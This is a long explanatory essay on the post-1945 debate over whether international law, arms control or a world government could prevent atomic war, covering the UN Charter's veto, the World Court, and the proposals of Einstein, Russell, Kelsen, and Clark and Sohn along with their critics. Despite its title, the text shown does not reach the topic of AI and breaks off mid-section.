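# Can a universal rule of law prevent catastrophic war? The debate over atomic weapons and its use in governing advanced AI

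## What could international law do against war when the atomic bomb appeared?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another. It covers borders, trade, shipping, the treatment of diplomats and, since the 1920s, whether a state may go to war at all. After the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, many scientists, lawyers and philosophers concluded that such rules were too weak to prevent atomic war, and that only a legal order binding every state could do so. Others answered that no such order could hold together, or that nobody could enforce it on a great power. Both sides argued from the law as it stood that summer: a 1928 treaty in which most governments had renounced war, the remnants of the League of Nations, and the Charter of the United Nations, which delegates had signed at San Francisco on 26 June.

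### Law without a legislature or a police force

Within a country, a parliament makes law that binds everybody, including the people who voted against it. A court can summon an unwilling defendant, and bailiffs can collect if he loses and refuses to pay. International law works differently. States make it themselves, by joining treaties or through custom, which is long practice that they come to regard as obligatory. A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, and an international court can hear a case only when the states on both sides have agreed that it may. If the loser ignores the judgment, other governments can choose whether to put pressure on it.

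These gaps stem from sovereignty, a state's claim to recognise no legal superior within its territory or in its decisions on war and peace. The founders of the UN left that claim largely in place. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and a later paragraph bars the UN from intervening in each state's domestic affairs, except when it is enforcing the peace.

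*World Peace Through the Rule of Law* (O'Donovan, 1966), a student thesis by a US Army lawyer, lists what any working legal order needs: an up-to-date body of law, machinery to apply it, acceptance by the people it governs, and compliance with judgments. International law in 1945 had plenty of rules and some machinery, but acceptance and compliance were patchy. O'Donovan thought the lack of codes, courts and police was a symptom of the world's disorder rather than its cause. In his view, states lacked a common will, and drafting new laws could not create one. If he was right, better institutions would not bring peace by themselves.

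### The promises of the 1920s

The governments that founded the League of Nations after the First World War hoped to make international law "the actual rule of conduct among Governments" (*The Covenant of the League of Nations*, United Nations copy). Members promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council before going to war, but they did not renounce war altogether. In Article 16, they agreed that if a member broke these promises, the others would treat the breach as an act of war against all of them and immediately cut off trade and finance with that member (*The League of Nations*, Facing History & Ourselves).

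The commitment on military force was much looser, because the Council could only recommend what forces each government should send. A resolution before the League's Fourth Assembly would have confirmed that each member's own authorities decided how far to use its army to defend another member. A single vote against the resolution defeated it. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, whose country had stayed out of the League, still cited it in 1928 to support his view that the Covenant placed no primary obligation on any country to go to war.

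Kellogg was then negotiating a different treaty, the Kellogg–Briand Pact, with Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. The text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), is very short and has two operative articles. In the first, the parties condemn war as a means of settling international controversies and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In the second, they agree to settle all disputes by peaceful means only. Fifteen governments signed the pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and by the end of October 1929 it had more than fifty parties, including the Soviet Union, China and Ethiopia. They set up no court and defined no terms. The only penalty is in the preamble, which says that a signatory that goes to war "should be denied the benefits" of the treaty, meaning roughly that the others are no longer bound to keep peace with it.

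The larger weakness was the exception for self-defence. In a speech that American diplomats passed on to London in a note of 23 June 1928 (digitised by the National Library of New Zealand), Kellogg explained that every nation kept the right to defend itself and that "it alone is competent to decide" whether circumstances required war. He refused to define self-defence because he thought an unscrupulous government could too easily arrange events to fit any agreed definition. This left each state to judge whether its own use of war was lawful.

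Japan, an original signatory of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, invaded Manchuria in 1931. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Kellogg-Briand Pact* (2021) fairly attributes the Pact's failure to undefined terms and a lack of enforcement. But Robert H. Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, later relied on the Pact in his opening speech of November 1945 (excerpted in The Jackson List, 2018). He argued that the statesmen of the 1920s, though timid, had made aggressive war illegal, and that Germany had agreed to this. The tribunal later convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, which it could do because Germany had already lost.

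### The Charter of 1945

The drafters at San Francisco tried to fix both the vague prohibition and the lack of enforcement. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. This goes further than the Pact, because a threat alone can break the rule and a government cannot escape it by calling its invasion an "incident", as Japan had done in Manchuria.

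Article 51 preserves self-defence, but on tighter terms than Kellogg's. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". It must report its actions to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. The state still makes the first judgment, but other governments can review it. Atomic weapons were not yet public knowledge when the Charter was drafted, and the word "atomic" does not appear in it. If an enemy has such weapons, a government that waits for an armed attack before fighting may lose a city in that attack.

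Enforcement belongs to the Security Council. In 1945 it had eleven seats: five permanent ones, for China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and six for members that the General Assembly elected for two years. (An amendment raised the total to fifteen in 1965.) The Council's powers under Chapter VII of the Charter follow a sequence:

- It determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39).
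- It may call on the parties to accept provisional measures, so that matters do not get worse (Article 40).
- It may order members to cut economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties (Article 41).
- If it considers these measures inadequate, it may act with air, sea or land forces (Article 42).

All members agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. On paper this was a great advance on the League of Nations, whose Council could only recommend military action.

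The Council had no troops of its own. Members were to provide them through special agreements under Article 43, each subject to ratification at home, and a committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct them. Until enough agreements existed, the five were to consult one another about joint action (Article 106). The negotiations went slowly. According to an early American speech at the UN, headed *United States of America*, four of the five military delegations had proposed principles for the agreements in April, but the Soviet Union first gave its views in September. The speaker added that governments could plan disarmament effectively only in step with these negotiations.

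Under Article 27, as it stood in 1945, any seven of the Security Council's eleven members could decide a procedural question. Every other decision needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could veto it. The only exception concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes, where a party to the dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI and one provision on regional arrangements. This exception does not cover Chapter VII, so the permanent members can still vote on enforcement against themselves.

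Smaller states saw the problem before they signed. In a cable home on 3 June, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), Australia's delegates reported that New Zealand had called the voting formula the great powers had agreed at Yalta far from clear. New Zealand had asked the four sponsoring governments to specify which decisions the veto covered, but Britain was the only great power that had responded. The four governments issued a joint statement four days after the cable, but the formula remained in place.

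The UN Charter was not yet in force when the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. It took effect on 24 October, once the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

### A court that needs the defendant's consent

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held its first sitting in April 1946. It decides cases between states and, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, has no jurisdiction over individuals. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, its founding document, but the Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent, for example, by agreeing to bring the particular dispute, through a clause in an earlier treaty, or by a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute.

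Such a declaration is the closest the system comes to compulsory jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case without the consent of the state being sued. States make it voluntarily, and the Statute (text in Tomuschat 2019) allows them to attach a condition of reciprocity or a time limit. Many states add further restrictions. In its declaration of August 2023, Canada excludes, among other things, disputes with Commonwealth members and disputes over certain fisheries measures, and it reserves the right to add exclusions with immediate effect.

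A 2024 copy of the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states. Iceland made a declaration in February 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. France and the United States once did but withdrew, and China and Russia are not on the list. The United States withdrew after Nicaragua brought a case against it. Nicaragua based the court's jurisdiction on its own declaration of 1929 and the American one of 1946 (International Court of Justice, 1984). The United States objected, lost on that point, and gave notice in 1985 that it was terminating its declaration.

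### If a permanent member attacks its neighbour

Suppose that soon after the UN Charter took effect, one of the Security Council's five permanent members, A, had sent its army into B, a small neighbour that was also a UN member.

If state A attacks state B, A has broken Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and B may fight back at once. Any other UN member may fight beside B, as long as they report to the Security Council. B may also bring the matter before the Council and take part in the discussion without a vote. Seven Council members can call a special meeting even if A objects, because the timing of meetings is a procedural matter.

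The Council might then recommend terms of settlement under Chapter VI. As a party to the dispute, A must abstain, and the resolution passes if seven of the other ten members vote for it, including all four of the other permanent members. A can ignore the resolution because it is only a recommendation.

The Council then votes under Chapter VII on a resolution that names A as the aggressor and orders an embargo. Ten members vote in favour and A votes against, so the resolution fails. No government is obliged to impose an embargo, let alone send soldiers. A can also block its own expulsion or suspension, because the General Assembly can expel or suspend a member only on the Council's recommendation.

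A cannot keep the Assembly from meeting. The great powers' deputies had agreed at San Francisco that calling a special session was a procedural matter, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian, and a majority of the members, 26 of the original 51, can demand a session without the Council's help. The Assembly cannot order anyone to act, but by a two-thirds vote it may condemn A and recommend that members act against it. It may do neither while the Council is still dealing with the dispute, unless the Council asks for its view.

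B could sue A in the International Court of Justice if A has consented to be sued. If B wins and A ignores the judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets B turn to the Security Council, but A can veto enforcement there. The other members can't amend the Charter without A's consent, because all five permanent members must ratify an amendment.

That leaves Article 51, which allows B and any states that choose to help it to wage war on A lawfully. If A and one of B's allies have atomic bombs, the law then permits the war it was supposed to prevent.

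### Stronger law, a federation, or limits on weapons

People who found this unsatisfactory wanted quite different remedies, but the phrase "rule of law" tended to obscure the differences. O'Donovan complained that Americans could not agree whether it was an objective, a programme or merely a slogan.

One ambition was to strengthen international law while leaving states sovereign. States would fill the gaps in the rules, accept the Court's jurisdiction and comply with its judgments more reliably. Curran's *The International Legal Order and the Rule of Law* describes the European jurists, among them Hersch Lauterpacht and René Cassin, who worked for something like this between the wars and again after 1945. They wanted a uniform, codified law without gaps. If common rules bound every state, no state could refuse the courts' jurisdiction, and somebody enforced the judgments, this would become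 a universal rule of law. It is doubtful that states could go that far and remain sovereign, because enforcing a judgment against a state requires someone stronger than that state.

Advocates of a world federation accepted that consequence. They proposed a world government with only listed powers, chiefly over armaments and war, that would leave other matters to the nations. It would make and enforce world law, which would bind individuals as well as states. O'Donovan found such schemes attractive but thought they focused too much on the institutions for keeping order and too little on the political and moral will needed to make them work.

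Arms control is a more modest approach, in which states stay sovereign and armed but agree to limit the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the member states.

If the director of a state arsenal secretly built atomic bombs that the rules forbid, the response would depend on the kind of rules in force. Under a stronger international law, another state would take his government to court, and his government would have to remedy the violation. In a federation, federal officers would arrest the director, and his government's orders would be no defence. Under an arms control agreement, the other parties would first have to discover the bombs. They could then protest, impose their own sanctions, or leave the agreement and build more bombs themselves.

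## Why did some hold that only universal law could prevent atomic war?

The idea that only a world authority could end war is older than the atomic bomb. In 1915 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell looked to a central world government strong enough to compel obedience (Blitz, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, 2000). The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen proposed a world court with compulsory jurisdiction in *Peace Through Law* (1944). Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer, called for a world federation in a 1945 book that eventually sold about 800,000 copies in thirty languages. *The Scapegoat* (1947), a review in The Spectator, observed that the book became a great success only after Hiroshima.

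Albert Einstein, who recommended Reves's book, did not think the bomb had changed the diagnosis. It had made an existing problem more urgent, wrote Einstein in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article of 1945 for the *Atlantic Monthly*, but it had not created a new one. (The broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the piece, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*.)

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but Reves, Einstein and Russell between them supplied the following steps:

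1. Sovereign states with no common law above them will sooner or later fight one another.
2. No state can keep the atomic bomb to itself for long, so rival great powers will all have it.
3. In a war between such powers, promises not to make or use the bomb will not hold.
4. Such a war would destroy civilisation, or come close to it.
5. Only an authority above the states, with laws that bind them all and a monopoly of the major weapons, can stop them from fighting.

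States must therefore either create such an authority or expect a catastrophe. Kelsen wrote before the atomic bomb, and his argument needed only the first step and a weaker version of the fifth.

Reves gave the first step its boldest form in *The Anatomy of Peace*, where he held that unregulated contact between sovereign groups is the only condition that creates war. A socialist reviewer, in *Book Review*, reduced his doctrine to two propositions: war always occurs between groups that exercise unrestricted sovereign power, whether tribes, dynasties, churches, cities or nations, and it ceases the moment they transfer that power to a larger unit. Florence and Siena, for example, fought repeatedly while each was sovereign, but nobody now expects them to fight.

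Taken literally, both propositions are false. Norway and Sweden have been sovereign neighbours since 1905 without fighting, and the American states went to war with each other in 1861 after some seventy years under a federal government. A weaker version is true, that sovereign states can fight with nobody to stop them and that a common government usually makes war between its parts less likely. Einstein's version is harder to refute than Reves's, because he said only that war was inevitable among sovereign nations "possessing great power".

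The second step, that other countries would build the bomb, soon proved correct. Within days of Hiroshima, Russell (1945) assumed in *The Atomic Bomb* that the Soviet Union and Britain would start building their own bombs. Einstein rejected the idea that no other country could afford one, because a government needed only the materials, the people and the decision to use them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952.

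The two men differed on the third step. Russell called a ban on making atomic weapons "futile" in a London speech in December 1947, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. Einstein thought promises could do some good. In his second *Atlantic* article, *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he urged the United States to keep its bombs solely to deter an atomic attack and to renounce using them first, though he did not expect this to be enough.

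Their estimates of the damage grew quickly. In August 1945 Russell imagined survivors living in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, without the means to build more bombs. Einstein guessed that year that two-thirds of humanity might die, but that enough educated people and books would remain to restore civilisation. By late 1947 he believed that little civilisation would survive, and Russell was warning of the probable end of all human, animal and vegetable life. No arsenal in 1947 could have done that, and neither man offered a calculation. But their argument does not depend on the most extreme forecast, since the death of two-thirds of humanity would be catastrophic enough to support it.

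The fifth step is the claim that only universal law could prevent atomic war. Russell argued that an authority with sole power to make the bombs would be irresistible, so wars would cease apart from brief revolts. This explains why such an authority might work if states created it, but it does not rule out every other way of keeping the peace. Einstein feared that a world government might become tyrannical, but he feared another war more.

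### How a small yearly risk adds up

Einstein declined to say when war would come, only that it was sure to. A simple calculation shows what would make this true.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that if no nuclear war has happened yet, the chance of one in any given year is 1%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war is then 0.99 for one year, 0.99² for two years, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, for a hundred years. The chance of at least one nuclear war in the century is about 63%. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of nuclear war within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

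| Constant yearly risk | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Cutting the yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.1% makes the next century much safer, but if the risk then stays constant, war is still certain in the long run. The cumulative chance of war reaches 63% after about a thousand years instead of a hundred.

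To have any chance of avoiding nuclear war forever, people must keep reducing the risk. If the risks in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of never having a war is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. As long as no single year makes war certain, this product is greater than zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The sum must be finite because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), so the product cannot exceed e raised to minus the sum, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit.

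If the yearly risk of nuclear war starts at 1% and each year's risk is 2% smaller than the last, the yearly risks add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 61%. If instead the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and war is certain eventually, but the chance of it within the first million years is only about 13%. For policy over the next century, how high the risk is now matters more than whether the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

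The calculation supports the claim that people must keep lowering the risk, but not any particular way of doing so. The conclusion that only universal law will suffice also requires the premise that no combination of deterrence, arms control, diplomacy and ordinary international law can reduce the yearly risk far enough. Reves's theory of war was meant to establish that premise, but the exceptions to his theory leave the premise unproved. A world government would also carry a yearly risk, because it could break down into civil war. Einstein conceded this by wanting to forbid members from leaving.

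### Kelsen's court

Kelsen agreed with the federalists that international law, unlike the law of a state, had no central monopoly of force, and he called it a "primitive" legal order for that reason. But he thought an effective world government was not yet possible, and he took the League of Nations' failure as evidence that, in the meantime, only an international judiciary could guarantee peace.

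Kelsen wanted states to begin by joining a new league whose members accepted a court's compulsory jurisdiction over their disputes. The court would be the league's central organ, and a council of the great powers would enforce its judgments. According to an article on the website E-IR, he wanted to create a judiciary first, then agencies to enforce the law, and finally a legislature. He pointed to legal history, in which courts had decided cases by custom long before parliaments made statutes. He also wanted international law to hold individuals responsible for breaking it, so that a minister who launched an illegal war could stand trial.

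This proposal would require much less of governments than Reves's or Einstein's. States would keep their armies and constitutions and give up only the right to refuse to be sued, a right they insisted on keeping at the San Francisco conference.

A court without a legislature also cannot settle disputes over what the law should be, which are a common cause of war. Suppose that state A holds a province under a valid treaty and state B wants it. If B sues, the court must find for A because the treaty is valid. B's complaint is about the law itself, which a judge has no power to change. Kelsen's plan would stop wars over what the law is, and it might stop B from attacking if the great powers were ready to enforce the judgment. It is less certain that they would enforce a judgment against each other, and after 1945 the attempt could have meant atomic war.

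### Einstein and the Soviet Union

In 1945 Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to begin by founding a world government and committing all their military strength to it. The Soviet government already distrusted the other two for keeping the bomb secret, so he suggested that Britain and the United States invite the Soviets to write the first draft of the constitution. One negotiator from each of the three countries would then settle the text, and smaller countries could join later or stay out.

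Einstein thought the United States should announce at once that it was ready to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. Until such a government existed, it should not give the secret to the Soviet Union or the UN. He compared doing so to an investor giving a prospective partner half his money before the two had agreed to work together. But if the United States kept the secret while moving toward world government only by small steps, he thought, its rivals would believe it was trying to dominate them.

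The new government would control all military matters and could intervene in a country where a minority oppressed the majority. He gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He acknowledged that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but said that conditions there did not in themselves threaten world peace. It is hard to find a principle behind this exemption, but it makes diplomatic sense, because the Soviet government would not have joined an organisation with a mandate to overthrow it.

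By November 1947 the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and Einstein had concluded that its leaders opposed any supranational authority on principle. He now proposed to invite them to join a world government and, if they refused, to start without them. He admitted that this carried "great peril", since the new body could easily turn into an alliance against the Soviet Union, and he attached conditions meant to prevent that:

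- The organisation would have no military secrets, and Soviet observers could attend every session at which it drafted laws or decided policy.
- Countries that stayed out would suffer no penalty, and the Soviet Union could join whenever it liked.
- Voters in each member country would elect their delegates by secret ballot, but members would not have to meet any other democratic standard.
- Members would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. Commanders would mix and distribute the units, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done, so that troops did not serve only in their home regions.
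- The organisation's powers would cover security alone, though Einstein suspected that it might also need some authority over economic matters.

Whatever Einstein intended, the secret ballot would have been a serious obstacle for a one-party state. The openness he wanted would also have let Soviet observers see every member's forces while the Soviet Union kept its own secrets. He accepted that risk because he expected the pooled forces to be strong enough despite it.

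Einstein's emphasis later shifted. In *Arms Can Bring No Security*, Einstein (1950) argued that cooperation between nations rests first on mutual trust and only second on courts and police. He still favoured a "restricted world government", but he thought international control might be of only secondary use, and he mentioned America's experience of Prohibition as a warning. This is a substantial concession, because if nations must trust one another before courts and police can work, creating these institutions will not by itself make nations safe.

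### Russell's ultimatum

Russell's article of August 1945 describes two plans. In the one he preferred, an international authority would take over all uranium supplies, existing bombs and bomb factories, with armed forces to protect them. He called this Utopian because he thought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other. In the second, the United States would use its temporary monopoly on atomic bombs to impose disarmament on every country that did not enter a close military alliance with it. Russell thought this might require one or two wars, but that they would be brief. He feared that Washington had too much respect for international justice to try this plan.

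On 1 September Russell wrote in a private letter that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. Seven weeks later he came close to advocating it in a magazine article, which Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*. He proposed a confederation of states that the Soviet Union would have time to consider joining. If it still refused, he argued, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

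In November 1947 Einstein and Russell argued by letter about an article in which Russell had written that the Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan because it expected that within a few years it could win an atomic war. Einstein offered to have the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired, reprint the article if Russell would alter several passages. Blitz identified Einstein's objections by matching his lettered comments to his marked copy of the article. Einstein objected that the American plan demanded Soviet compliance at once but let the United States decide when to hand over its methods and its bombs. He added that the Soviet leaders also feared that large numbers of Western inspectors would unsettle their country, and that an article implying that they planned to attack would encourage the many Americans who were already thinking of striking first.

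Russell refused, replying that the only hope for peace, and a slender one, "lies in frightening Russia". He had supported appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. He denied having accused the Soviet Union of planning aggression. He said it might only expect to have to defend itself, but that the right policy was the same in either case, a position that would have alarmed a Soviet general.

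Scholars still disagree about what to call this policy. Blitz describes it as a conditional threat that Russell made to prevent a war, and denies that he was advocating one. Ray Perkins calls it conditional advocacy of preventive war, meaning that the West ought to fight if the Soviet Union refused international controls even under threat of war. Perkins's description seems better, because such a threat works only if those who make it are prepared to carry it out. In a speech in December 1947, Russell said that an alliance must be willing to coerce a recalcitrant minority, if necessary by war. According to The Spectator (1996), when the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered that it was "entirely true". But both scholars recognise that he hoped the Soviet Union would give way without a fight.

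The yearly-risk calculation shows why the ultimatum was tempting. Suppose the ultimatum carries a one-off chance q of atomic war and, if war is avoided, a new world authority cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of a century without atomic war is then (1 − q) × 0.905, compared with 0.366 if the yearly risk stays at 1%. On these invented figures, and if every atomic war is equally bad, the ultimatum is worth making even if q is 59%. Russell had another reason to favour it, because he thought a war in which only one side had the bomb would be far less destructive than a later one.

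If the rivals could instead reduce the yearly risk to 0.2% by other means, such as arms control or deterrence, their chance of a century without atomic war would be 0.819 with no ultimatum. An ultimatum would improve that chance only if q were below about 9.5%. A person convinced that only a world authority can reduce the risk will therefore accept great danger to create one, and if he is wrong, he may cause the war he is trying to prevent.

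Russell's policy could also work only for a limited time. He explained years later, in a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, that he had wanted to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. Once the Soviet Union had caught up, a threat of war could no longer serve that purpose, so he looked for new methods.

### Clark and Sohn's revised Charter

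Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and the Harvard professor Louis Sohn, produced the most detailed design. Their *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) is a 540-page proposal to abolish war by amending the United Nations Charter. *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, a sympathetic account by Baratta, a fellow of the World Federalist Institute, describes it as a minimal plan of world government. By contrast, a draft world constitution that Robert Hutchins and other academics published in 1948 aimed to establish justice as well as peace. The figures below come from Clark and Sohn's first edition.

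Clark and Sohn first had to design a body fit to make law. In the General Assembly of 1958, India, with more than 400 million people, had one vote, and so did Iceland, with fewer than 200,000. This mattered little while the Assembly could only make recommendations, but large countries were unlikely to let such a body pass binding laws about their armies. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* mentions that Clark had criticised the rule of one country, one vote. Their plan gave more populous countries more votes and had the people of each country elect its representatives, who would vote on their own judgement rather than on their government's instructions.

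The new Assembly would have the main responsibility for keeping the peace. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council and carry out the Assembly's laws. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would sit on it permanently, but none would have a veto. Britain and France would lose the permanent seats they had held since 1945.

All countries would then disarm in stages over ten years, until only a new World Peace Force had weapons. Inspectors would check whether governments were complying. But Sohn had already pointed out, in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955), that inspectors can control future production but "can't inspect the past". A government could declare most of the bombs it had made and hide the rest.

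That problem gets worse as disarmament goes on. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombs, hides 20, and scraps the other 980 in ten equal yearly steps. The hidden bombs are 2% of its arsenal at the start, but about 17% after nine years, when only 98 declared bombs remain. A year later, if every other country has disarmed honestly, those 20 are the only nationally owned atomic bombs in the world. Few governments would take the last steps unless something could offset such a reserve. In 1955 Sohn proposed a UN police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the great powers might have hidden. Einstein had also wanted the UN to have atomic bombs, solely as a deterrent. On either man's view, countries could safely give up their own bombs only if a world organisation kept some, which raises the question of who would restrain the organisation.

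Clark and Sohn also dealt with disputes that Kelsen's court could not settle, such as B's claim to A's province. They proposed a World Conciliation Board of five mediators and a World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people whom the Assembly would elect for life. "Equity" was the old English practice of letting a royal judge give a just remedy when the common law offered none. The Tribunal might recommend a referendum in the province even though A's treaty was valid. If four-fifths of the Assembly accepted the recommendation, it would bind both states, and the UN could enforce it with economic sanctions and, in the last resort, the Peace Force.

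Under a four-fifths threshold, 101 votes in an assembly of 500 could block any settlement. Clark and Sohn took the veto away from individual great powers but gave one to any group with slightly more than a fifth of the votes. Many quarrels would have stayed unresolved, as they do now, and peace would have depended mainly on neither side having an army.

World courts could directly try any individual accused of breaking the new system's laws, including heads of government. This part of the plan most resembled law inside a country, and Baratta argues that the Peace Force would have had to fight no more often than a democratic state's army does at home.

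Clark and Sohn relied on persuading governments that a practical route to disarmament served a common interest, rather than on Russell's threats or Einstein's partial world government. But because they proposed to amend the UN Charter, any permanent member could veto the abolition of its own veto. The enlarged third edition of *World peace through world law* (Clark and Sohn, 1966) was subtitled "two alternative plans".

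Baratta says the book contributed substantially to the disarmament movement of the following years. In September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on staged disarmament, inspection that no state could veto and a UN peace force. Their text was a statement of principles for later negotiations, so Baratta is too generous in calling it a complete plan. The two governments never turned it into a treaty.

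## Could a world authority enforce peace on great powers?

McCloy and Zorin's principles left open what would happen if a great power signed a treaty, scrapped its weapons and later changed its mind. Critics of world government had been raising this problem and several related ones since the 1940s. The objections in this section would apply even if everyone shared a religion, language and culture, as long as people lived in separate states and some of those states were much stronger than others.

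### Can a government create the community it needs?

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was sceptical of world government even before the atomic bomb. Niebuhr (1942) divided planners of the post-war world into idealists, who wanted a single global government, and historical realists, who doubted that one was possible. After the war, a thousand prominent people petitioned the president to call a constitutional convention for the world. In *World Community and World Government* (republished in 2021), Niebuhr was glad that few church leaders were among them. He wrote that a Christian must deal with human nature as it is, and that conceiving an ideal solution was not enough.

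Niebuhr made his full case in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, except as a tyranny, and that a government has only a limited power to unite the people under it. In his account, most people obey most laws because the laws roughly match their community's idea of justice, and the police deal with the few who disobey. If half the population rejected the laws, no police force could cope, and the government would have to fight a war or give way.

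World federalists liked to cite the American founders, who had turned thirteen quarrelsome states into one country. Niebuhr replied that the states had already fought Britain together. The Constitution's preamble speaks of forming "a more perfect Union", which implies that one already existed. Niebuhr accepted that trade, a sense of duty to all humanity and the fear of atomic war drew nations together, but he thought these forces weak. He knew of no case in which peoples had united because they feared each other, though fear of a common enemy had often united them.

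France and West Germany are a partial exception. They put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1951, partly because France feared another German war. But both countries also feared the Soviet Union, and American troops were stationed in Germany, so the case does not show that mutual fear is enough.

Robert Hutchins, one of the academics behind the draft world constitution of 1948, found a reply to this kind of argument in Aristotle. In a passage quoted in *Thomas Aquinas and the World State* (Hutchins, 1976), Aristotle says that villages unite into a state to meet "the bare needs of life", and that the state continues for the sake of a good life. If that is right, people can share a government before they feel much for one another, provided they have a problem none of them can solve alone. Hutchins admitted that Aristotle was describing an ideal, and that the Greek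 cities in Herodotus and Thucydides did not much resemble it.

Modern history has better evidence for the same reply, because some governments did create the nations they ruled. In 1863 French officials found that people in about a quarter of the country's communes spoke no French. Schools and conscription changed that within a few generations. But French kings had joined these regions together over centuries, often by conquest, and the state already had an army there. The example supports Hutchins on what a government can do once it exists, but it doesn't resolve Niebuhr's doubts about how to start one without conquest.

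Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer who became a leading American theorist of international politics, accepted much of the federalists' reasoning in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). A study guide by SuperSummary quotes his view that national societies owe their peace to a state "endowed with supreme power within the national territory". According to *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (Speer, 1968), he concluded that permanent peace requires a world state, and that a world state requires a world community. But he thought such a community could not exist until statesmen had eased the conflicts between nations by skilful diplomacy.

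Morgenthau held a similar view of law. According to E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*, he thought domestic legal rules would have no effect without a society to sustain them.

Morgenthau judged whether a world state was possible by three tests borrowed from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, and concluded that it failed all three. First, the people must be willing to accept the new government, or at least not so unwilling that they prevent it. Second, they must be willing and able to do what is needed to keep it standing. Third, they must be willing and able to do what it requires of them so that it can serve its purpose.

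Speer objected that Mill had asked three simple questions about people's willingness, and had not required a full-blown society to exist first. He cited opinion polls from the United States and other Western countries in which between a large minority and a substantial majority, depending on the wording, favoured a world government strong enough to keep the peace. These polls are relevant to Mill's first test but provide little evidence on the other two, because people can tell a pollster they favour a world government without being willing to let it tax their income or arrest their president.

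Morgenthau's policy recommendations did not fit well with his theory. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012), an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, quotes the judgement that his world state was "effectively speculation" because it had little chance of success and high risks of failure. Morgenthau recommended the balance of power for the actual conflict with the Soviet Union, and in the late 1950s he criticised President Eisenhower for being too averse to war.

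Even if Niebuhr and Morgenthau were right about community, they had not found a way to secure permanent peace without a world government, and Morgenthau agreed with the federalists that there was none. Their objection does undermine the advice to create a world government at once, which many atomic scientists who wanted one had already come to doubt. *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, published by Teaching Social Studies, quotes an early statement that Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, prepared for the Chicago group. The statement conceded that world government was unlikely "within the short time available" before the arms race became dangerous, so scientists had reason to work for more immediate goals.

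### The Soviet scientists and Einstein

In 1947 the Moscow magazine *New Times* published an open letter to Einstein from four Soviet scientists: Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences; the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov; and the physicist Abram Ioffe. The following year Einstein's own Emergency Committee reprinted the attack, *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948), with his reply so that American readers could compare the two.

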